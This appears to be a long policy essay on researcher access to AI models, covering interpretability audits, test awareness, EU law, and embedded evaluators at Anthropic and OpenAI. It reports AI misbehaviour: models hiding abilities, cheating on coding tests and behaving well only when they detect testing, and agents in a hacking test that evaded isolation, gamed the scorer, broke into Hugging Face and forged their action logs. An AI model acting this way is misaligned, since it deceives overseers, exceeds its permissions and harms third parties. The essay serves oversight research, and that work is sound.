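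Damage from training can also have the opposite effect, making internal tools perform worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the models from the *Pando* experiment. These scored 14 per cent lower than the original model for the quality of their conversation and less than half as well for how natural their reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained models on the same rules by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. They saw a similar link in 19 models from another project. The link is a correlation, but some internal tools may have done badly because the test models were in poor condition, which is a good reason not to dismiss those tools based on one set of small models.

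The choice of auditor matters too. In *AuditBench*, where the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, sparse autoencoders on one model picked out patterns related to programming contests, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed it. Another tool altered activations to make the models more honest, but they often admitted to faults they did not have. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might get more from the same tools. It might also write better prompts, so it isn't obvious whether the tools or prompting would gain more.

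Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, and point to studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on applied tasks. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, and reports that techniques of this kind make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. But easier detection does not prove that a model has no faults, so a law could not expect outsiders to certify a model as safe using tools that examine its internals. Outsiders could still use these tools to find leads and then confirm them in other ways, which is how the tools helped in *AuditBench*.

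### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

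If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same results as a model that never had it, so more prompts of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. They conclude that behavioural tests can establish that a model has an ability, or measure its bias, but cannot establish that it has no hidden objective.

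Their argument shows that behavioural evidence is incomplete, but this doesn't make internal evidence good. They say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap. They also cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But the probes in the newer study by Goyal and colleagues seemed just as good until they were tested on a kind of lie that was not in their training data.

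Researchers at Anthropic made better use of internal access when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. They identified activation patterns associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, cites Anthropic's work on this model as an influence on his team's change of direction. The method makes an ordinary behavioural test more informative without requiring anyone to read the model's aims from its activations, and it worked on a commercial model with no planted secret. An outside team with only prompts could try to make its tests more realistic, but could not directly suppress these activation patterns.

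### Which questions need deeper access

A rule modelled on the Sega ruling would require each research question to be judged separately, and some would not justify access to a model's internals. A team measuring whether a model treats two groups differently has no good claim to that access, because the team needs only enough queries and some protection against losing its account.

A team that wants to check whether a company is reporting its model's real answers has a much stronger case for deeper access. In the simulations, predictions alone were useless for this check, but even the raw scores helped. Nobody has yet shown the same for a large commercial model. A law might also deal with part of the problem by punishing companies that substitute answers.

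Research on concealed abilities is a strong case for giving researchers fine-tuning access. In the sandbagging game, prompts failed to recover the hidden ability, while further training recovered it every time. A company can offer fine-tuning through an API without revealing the model's weights or activations, so this research may need less access than the term "white-box" implies.

The benefit of deeper access is harder to judge for hidden aims. Deeper access gives a team more ways to look for them, and these become more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. But in the broadest comparison, black-box techniques found more hidden behaviours than internal tools did. So the experiments do not show that a team must see a model's activations to discover that it has a hidden aim. They give more support to the narrower claim that a team needs internal access to suppress a model's recognition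 of tests, and that doing so can change the results.

The need is clearest for research on the tools themselves. Outside researchers can develop a lie detector on an open model, but they cannot test whether it works on a proprietary one without seeing that model's activations. The public has to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of how well such tools work. Even a legislator who applied the necessity condition strictly could grant researchers access to a model's internals for this purpose before anyone had shown that the tools were reliable.

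## Surveys and natural experiments on research access

Controlled experiments compare what auditors find with different tools, but they don't show what researchers would do if a law gave them those tools. Some guidance comes from researchers' own accounts of what they lack, and from economic studies of what happened after owners lost some of their control over books, laboratory mice and gene sequences.

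### What researchers say they lack

For their 2023 paper, Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers, most of them for about half an hour. Six worked at universities, four at AI companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies. Seven of the 12, all primarily academics, said access influences which projects they pursue. One said their lab had chosen other projects to avoid limits on access. Another wanted to study how further training changes a model's behaviour, which requires a practical way to train the model.

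One team also started thinking about an earlier project again after OpenAI made ChatGPT available through its API a few weeks before the interview. The team had tried using feedback written by language models to improve such models, but got mediocre results on an older OpenAI model.

Eight interviewees complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour, assuming that the developer had fine-tuned the model with human feedback. The researcher later learned that the developer had not, which invalidated the explanation.

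The interviews give less support for giving researchers access to models' internals. Interviewees who evaluate models' behaviour said they could still do useful work by prompting through an API, though one PhD student found the cost a barrier. Only two interviewees worked on interpretability, and Bucknall and Trager thought that field was not yet held back by lack of access to large models, because its methods were too immature to use on them. This was part of why they left internals out of the research API they recommended. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has intervened on a commercial model's internals to suppress its recognition that it is being tested.

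Bucknall and Trager also collected 66 published safety papers, starting with the output of five AI organisations and adding papers that cited it. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models that their own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open models and five used an API. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. The sample probably overstates the companies' share of the field, because it began with their own papers. But it suggests that academics study the models they can get, which are often not the ones most people use.

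In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) paid more attention to who controls access. They combined company documents with interviews of outside researchers, mostly from March and April 2024, and covered OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Researchers often could not access the base model (the model before its developer adapts it for users) or the filters around the finished product. Most of the companies were unclear about which version of a model was running, which made results hard to reproduce. None shared information about how people used its models.

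Harrington and Vermeulen also worried that companies could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They recommended that policymakers create an independently run access programme. An API that offered more access would not solve that problem if the company still decided who could use it.

Both studies asked people who want access to describe their own needs. Neither required them to say what they would give up for it, so the answers may overstate how much they need it. Some of the complaints are also out of date. In 2023, one interviewee wanted to study how a model keeps track of what x and y stand for, but the open models of the time did this badly. Open models have improved a great deal since. The answers are decent evidence that access affects what researchers choose to study, but they do not show whether the abandoned projects would have found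 anything worth knowing.

### Countries with looser copyright

Economists have tried to measure results instead, by comparing countries whose copyright laws differ. In a preliminary 2015 paper, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, Handke, Guibault and Vallbé searched a large database and found 18,441 journal articles on data mining from 1993 to 2014. They assigned each article to its main author's country, then calculated data mining's share of all research articles for each country and year, so that large countries would not score higher merely by publishing more.

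They then classified each country's law by whether an academic who already had lawful access to material could mine it without the owner's permission. A country-year in the table is one country in one year.

| Could academics mine without consent? | Examples | Country-years | Data-mining articles per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Most of the EU, Switzerland, Brazil | 528 | 0.54 |
| Probably not | Australia, India, Thailand | 162 | 0.67 |
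| Probably | United States; Taiwan from 2003 | 71 | 1.64 |
| Yes | Japan from 2010; UK from 2014 | 6 | 0.60 |

After adjusting for income, population, the rule of law and total research output, Handke and colleagues estimated that countries in the "probably" group published about 1.5 more data-mining articles per thousand than countries in the "no" group. That gap is very large, since the "no" group averaged about half an article per thousand. Among countries that required consent, data mining was rarer where the rule of law was stronger, as one would expect if copyright mainly deters researchers who obey it.

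The last row fits the overall result poorly, because the countries with the clearest permission did hardly any better than those with none. It contains only six country-years, five from Japan and one from the UK, and Handke and colleagues expected new exceptions to take longer to have their full effect. If that row is discounted, however, the result depends on the "probably" group, which includes the United States and several Asian economies with strong computing industries.

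The statistical model gives each country its own baseline but assumes that these baselines are unrelated to copyright law. This assumption is hard to believe for the United States, which had fair use and a large technology sector throughout the period. The researchers had no usable data on funding for data mining or the age of each country's academics. The 2015 model also does not adjust for the year. Data mining was growing quickly, and most countries that entered the "probably" group did so in the second half of the period, so some of the gap may reflect that growth.

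The final version, *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (2021), reached the same main conclusions using what Handke and colleagues call quasi-experimental designs. They also added the spread of broadband to their controls. This makes the link more credible, although the study still compares countries that differ in many ways besides copyright.

Michael Palmedo studied research exceptions more generally, using a database from PIJIP (2018), an intellectual property research programme at American University. PIJIP asked legal experts in 21 countries how their copyright exceptions had changed between 1970 and 2016, and scored each feature of the law from 0 (absent) to 3 (clearly present). The scores reflect court rulings as well as statutes, but they depend partly on judgement.

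Palmedo (2017), in *The Impact of Copyright Exceptions for Researchers on Scholarly Output*, compared changes in countries' research exceptions with publishing in health and science subjects. Scientists in countries that adopted more robust exceptions published more papers and books in later years. The link was stronger in lower-income countries, where high journal prices presumably restrict access most, and in countries where copyright was otherwise strict.

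The order of events makes it less likely that a boom in publishing caused the legal change. But a government that widens its research exception may also be expanding its universities, and the added funding could explain the extra papers. PIJIP also found that exceptions had become more open over time in every country in its sample, so the sample has no country with unchanged law to compare against.

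Officials have been cautious about this kind of evidence. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible reforms, cites research linking fair use to 5.25 per cent higher research spending by technology and hardware firms. It also cites an industry study that found more AI investment in countries with flexible copyright, but adds that this does not imply causation. The government called parts of the evidence incomplete and put no monetary value on any of its options.

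### Books, mice and genes

Studies of particular research materials come closer to an experiment, because an outside event opened some materials and left similar ones alone.

During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books without the owners' consent. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) compares later citations of these books with citations of Swiss science books, whose copyrights the programme did not affect. It also compares citations of the German books by authors writing in English, who could benefit from the reprints, with citations by those writing in other languages. Both comparisons show that the programme increased use of the books. Much of the gain came from scientists at less wealthy institutions, whose libraries could now afford copies.

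An earlier version of the paper linked each 10 per cent fall in price to 43 per cent more citations. A response this strong probably reflects more than price, since the war had also made German books hard to import. The study's main weakness is that American publishers chose which books to reprint, and presumably chose ones that American scientists wanted. Comparing citations of the same book in different languages controls for the book's quality, but not for a specifically American surge of interest in its subject.

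In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice, one of which produced animals prone to cancer. It restricted how scientists could share the mice and claimed an interest in discoveries they made with them. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements with DuPont that let non-profit researchers use the mice on much easier terms.

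In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues tracked how often later research cited the papers that first described these mice, and compared the change with citations of papers on other laboratory mice that the agreements did not affect. Research using the newly opened mice increased, largely because of scientists and institutions that had not worked with them before. These newcomers also explored a wider range of topics. Owners often warn that openness will discourage invention, but Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice.

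The National Institutes of Health negotiated the agreements because scientists were complaining, so the timing was not random. Scientists may have complained most about mice that were about to become popular anyway. The agreements also changed several things at once, including the paperwork, the legal risk and the supply of animals, so readers cannot tell from the study which of these mattered most.

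The human genome case most closely resembles that of AI companies, because the owner relied more on contracts than on patents. The company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project and sequenced some genes first. It let academics consult its data for non-commercial research, but barred them from passing it on and charged companies for commercial use. Its control over each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, which the project had done for all of Celera's genes by 2003.

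Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had held with genes that were public from the start. Celera's genes attracted 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development, such as diagnostic tests, and the gap persisted after the data became free. Because the public project may have sequenced the most medically promising genes first, Williams also followed individual genes before and after Celera lost control of them. This removes fixed differences between genes, but doesn't rule out that interest in a gene was already changing.

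*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Bhaven Sampat and Williams, 2019), a later study, complicates the lesson because it found that patents on human genes had on average no important effect on later research. One plausible explanation is that scientists can read a patent and plan their work around it, whereas Celera controlled the data itself. If so, control over information harms research more than a legal monopoly over its use does, and a proprietary AI model resembles Celera's database more than a patented gene.

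### From cheaper copies to hosted access

In all these cases the material became cheaper or easier to use, and the owner did not have to run anything for the new users. German publishers had no part in the American reprints, and the public genome project put its sequences online. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit breeding centre in Maine, bred and shipped the mice, while DuPont mainly had to stop insisting on its old terms.

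The laboratory's role is a reasonable model for a trusted third party that hosts AI systems. But a scientist who receives a pair of mice can breed more, while every hosted experiment uses some of the host's capacity. The growth in research after the mice became available is therefore weak evidence of how many studies a hosted AI system could support.

The materials were also less secret than a model's internals. Scientists could already buy the German books, read papers about the mice, and consult Celera's sequences if they accepted its terms. Most outsiders have never been able to see a model's activations. Access to them could therefore bring a larger benefit, or a smaller one if few people have the skills to use them, and the studies cannot show which.

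These studies also show only part of how owners respond. German publishers could hardly adjust their plans to suit wartime American policy, and Celera had already done its sequencing when the public project caught up. Only the mouse study directly tested whether invention slowed. Its result is encouraging, but many of the mice came from academic laboratories, which have reasons to create new ones besides selling them. An AI company deciding whether to build its next model may weigh the loss of control differently.

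The evidence fairly consistently supports access for many researchers over access for a few chosen ones. After the agreements with DuPont, the extra research came mainly from newcomers, so a private deal for a handful of leading laboratories would have missed much of the gain. The cheap reprints most helped scientists whose universities could not afford the originals. A company that selects a few well-known auditors is likely to choose people who, like the wealthy universities, already have money, contacts and a reputation. Celera's terms are also a warning, because research on its genes suffered even though academics could consult the data.

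The mouse agreements were limited to non-profit researchers, much as the EU's text and data mining exception covers research organisations. But any scientist who met the conditions could take part without persuading DuPont that the project was worthwhile. An access law could likewise set objective conditions for researchers and give the company no say over which questions they study.

But these studies count papers, citations and products, which favours broad access because a hundred new users will usually write more papers than five. An auditor who checks whether a particular model hides dangerous abilities may write only one report, yet it could be worth more than all those papers if it stops a harmful release. When the question is known and the test is agreed, a second or third auditor can usefully check the first one's work, but a hundredth adds almost nothing. Wide access is therefore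 more useful for open-ended research on concealed aims than for routine checks on whether a company has followed its own safety rules.

Some kinds of access cost more to provide than others, which is a reason to give different researchers different levels. Bucknall and Trager suggest shallow access for a large group and more sensitive access for those who have earned greater trust, with each project getting only what it needs. The economic studies mainly support the first part, giving legislators a reason to open the cheaper kinds of access to every qualified researcher: stable model versions, word probabilities, control over the format of a conversation and perhaps fine-tuning. They offer much less support for letting a few auditors read a model's activations. The case for that has to rest on the experiments and on the danger the model poses.

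## Access schemes in operation

Several schemes already give outsiders access to technology companies' non-public material. Some are based on a law or a court order, and others depend on an invitation from the company.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closest to a general right of research access. Article 40 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give data to vetted researchers, whom a public authority has approved. The procedure for non-public data began on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect.

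Under the article, applicants must belong to a research organisation as the 2019 copyright directive defines it. EU legislators took a definition written for people who mine papers they can already read and used it to decide who may ask for data that a company has never released.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a video platform's recommendations lead teenagers towards material about self-harm.

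1. The team applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland. It can also apply through the regulator in its own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes the file on.
2. The regulator vets the team. Its members must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The data must be necessary and proportionate, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU or how well platforms reduce them. The regulator has 80 working days to decide.
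3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request, which specifies the data and how the platform should provide access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on two grounds only. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, trade secrets in particular. It must also propose another way of meeting the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
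5. The platform gives access through the interface named in the request, such as a database or an API. For sensitive data this can be a secure environment that the researchers cannot copy from, which is a form of hosted access.

The fourth step is the most useful one for anybody drafting a law on AI models. A platform that refuses a request on trade secret grounds must offer an alternative, and a public authority judges whether it is good enough. The third step also helps, because a platform can ignore a letter from a university, but if it ignores the regulator's request, the company can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

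The scheme's slowness is a weakness. Eighty working days is about four months, and an objection can add another month before any data arrive. That delay is tolerable for a study of social media over several years, but an AI company may have replaced its model by then. A team studying a particular model would therefore need the company to keep the old version running.

Researchers also have to know what data exists before they can request it, so the Commission's rules require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. AI companies would need a similar duty, because outsiders may not know which logs and internal tests the companies have.

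### Enforcement against X

Article 40 also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and share counts. No regulator has to approve each project, and researchers from non-profit bodies outside universities can qualify.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The fine was partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting this data on their own, for instance by scraping, and that X's application process put up needless barriers. The fine also covered misleading verification badges and a poor archive of advertisements. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome.

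The X case took two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, which is too long for a doctoral student who needed the data at the start to wait. A fine also goes into public funds and does not by itself give researchers any data. The dispute was over public posts, and a company willing to fight over those will probably fight harder over internal records. A law on AI models would therefore need a way to order access quickly while the dispute over penalties continues.

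### Whether the Act reaches AI models

The Digital Services Act regulates services rather than models, but some services are built on models. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for a very large search engine.

Even for a chatbot under the strictest duties, Article 40 gives researchers data, mostly records the company already keeps. Conversation logs or safety test results might qualify. Interpretability researchers usually need records that do not exist until they run their own experiments on the model, and Article 40 does not plainly oblige a company to let outsiders do that. A rule for AI would have to cover running experiments as well as handing over files.

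### The European Commission's own access

The EU's AI Act provides for access to AI models, but not for researchers in general. Its powers work in two stages. In the first, under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation it must keep under the Act and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

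If that information is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before requesting access, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that refuse access.

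Any outside experts the Commission appoints must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. An academic could well be appointed, but would work on the Commission's question and under its duty to protect trade secrets and source code. A researcher with a different concern can only try to persuade the scientific panel to alert the Commission.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers choose their own question but does not clearly entitle them to run a model. The EU's AI Act lets officials, but not researchers, access the model.

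### What the Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories commit to having qualified external evaluators test any model with systemic risk before release. They are exempt if the model is similar to another that has already proved safe enough, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one.

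After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering), and the version with the fewest safeguards. The last matters because a refusal from a heavily safeguarded chatbot is weak evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards. Signatories can choose to provide access through an API, on their premises, or on hardware they supply.

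The Code also contains a safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service and not misusing personal data. Longpre and colleagues had asked for a similar pair of promises in 2024. Evaluators must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, but that procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 working days unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

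That time limit is the Code's best provision for researchers. But the company picks the evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes, and decides how many are "adequate". The list of three also leaves out activations and gradients, so it is mostly a promise of better black-box access.

### Inspection by court order

Copyright litigation has also given copyright owners, but not researchers, access to information held by AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train models. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a judge settles disputes about what that includes.

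OpenAI set up two virtual machines so that the Times and other newspapers could search its training data. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours looking for copies of the newspapers' articles when, in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure, so the newspapers' team had to redo much of the work.

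The newspapers' lawyers did not think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed the blame. The episode still shows that researchers who work on a company's machines need a copy of their notes and results that its staff cannot delete.

A longer dispute concerned ChatGPT users' conversations, which the newspapers wanted in order to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations, then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant ones. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

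The main objection concerned users' privacy. The judges relied on three protections: the sample was a very small part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI held, OpenAI would first remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the logs and how they could use them.

Judges can make an AI company open sensitive records and can work out reasonable conditions for access. But they can do this only when someone has a legal claim and the records are relevant to it. A researcher who merely suspects that a model conceals its aims has no such claim. The newspapers' experts work for one side of a case, and a protective order generally prevents them from publishing what they saw in a scientific paper.

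### Evaluators inside Anthropic

AI companies gave outsiders internal access for single exercises earlier in 2026 and began to set up embedded teams in the autumn. In September, Anthropic committed to stronger third-party assessment and joined other companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A month later, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access".

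Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

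Anthropic says it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public their conclusions. This is a sensible way to handle secrecy, but the public has to trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR can see similar things to a resident examiner, but it is there by Anthropic's choice, whereas a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

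### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors (outside evaluators who work inside the company): METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

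NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had suggested. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-level". Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review the internal tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). They will have access to a handful of models with raw chains of thought, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and to many transcripts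 from earlier training and test runs.

OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant the team's requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements can go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

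The second and fourth of those questions would be hard to answer from a chatbot account, and the other two impossible. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model, shortly before release, come too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by prompting the model. Apollo Research has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it markets itself as an embedded evaluator, but the argument is still good, and the incident it cites supports it.

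### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and describes how the access worked.

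They spent six days at OpenAI, having agreed with the company on seven questions beforehand. Three covered basic facts, such as which models took part and what instructions they had. The other four covered what the agents did and in what order, how they collaborated, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's plans to prevent another one.

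The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Many had impossible tasks because the flaws they had been told to exploit could not be exploited. They used these messages to look for ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

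Some agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one successful forgery, in which the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The forgeries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

Nobody could have learned this by prompting a released model. One agent, for example, organised the work of hundreds of others, and the investigators could trace its instructions only by matching messages to the private reasoning of the agents that wrote and read them. The evidence was all text, consisting of messages and transcripts, and most of the value came from seeing the company's records rather than the model's activations. Discussions of black-box and white-box access tend to omit this kind of access because they classify access by how much a researcher can see of the model, without considering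 how much the researcher can see of the company.

### How the company's choices shaped the inquiry

OpenAI originally invited the team for two days and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators wrote in drafts that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI asked them back twice. By the last visit it had added a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

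The additional data changed the account considerably. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They did not learn until the third visit that it was the name of the agent that had been organising the others. If the inquiry had stopped after two days, as first planned, they would not have corrected this mistake. No rule obliged OpenAI to extend the inquiry.

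The researchers could check some of what they received. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had sent each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team saw no sign that it had. These checks partly address the worry that a host might show researchers doctored material, because a large, interconnected set of records is hard to trim without leaving gaps.

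The team could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. It also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. OpenAI withheld some context about the model's training.

Computing power mattered about as much as access. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using around $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that they made many mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. It could not rule out that they had misled the investigators on purpose. A university team with a right to the same records but no such budget could have done very little with them. A team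 that wanted to avoid using OpenAI's own model would have needed to bring another one into a secure building.

### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They kept the right to say whether the cuts had affected their conclusions, and stated that nothing important was missing except where they noted it.

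METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after the next incident. Its investigators write that these considerations influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Researchers with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether a company would invite them back.

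Redaction mattered much more in a later case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

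Anthropic also had broader redaction rights over that assessment than under the terms it had announced three weeks earlier for the embedded team. According to Сизов, Anthropic cannot veto the embedded team's reports and can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. In the assessment of AI research, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

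Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company a week later in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White concedes that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

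White says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI likely accounts for most of the acceleration. Elected politicians who wanted to know how METR reached these conclusions had to rely on an account they could not check.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal capacity against relying on such trust, a month before the investigators' employer ran into these redactions. Cotra considers it premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An accountant can certify a company's books in a sentence because other accountants know what the sentence implies. An AI evaluator who reports that the risk is low has no such shared standards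 to rely on, and the field will not develop any if the evidence stays hidden.

Companies can restrict what is published about a whole subject, as well as individual passages. Transluce will test at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but it is not allowed to publish results about them. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Apollo Research considers models in internal use the most worrying, but the public will get no independent account of them from this pilot.

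In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has led to a dispute over how much information from audits of AI companies must be made public.

### What non-public material has changed

A redacted review can still be useful if the private evidence changes the reviewer's conclusions. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's writing about misalignment is a good example. Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training.

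After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader with only the public version would have reached the same verdict on the level of risk but misunderstood what was keeping it low, which would matter as soon as more capable models arrived.

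METR reached a similar conclusion about the risk that AI might automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

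This kind of access can also influence the company's own account. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it published its original review with an updated one that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report.

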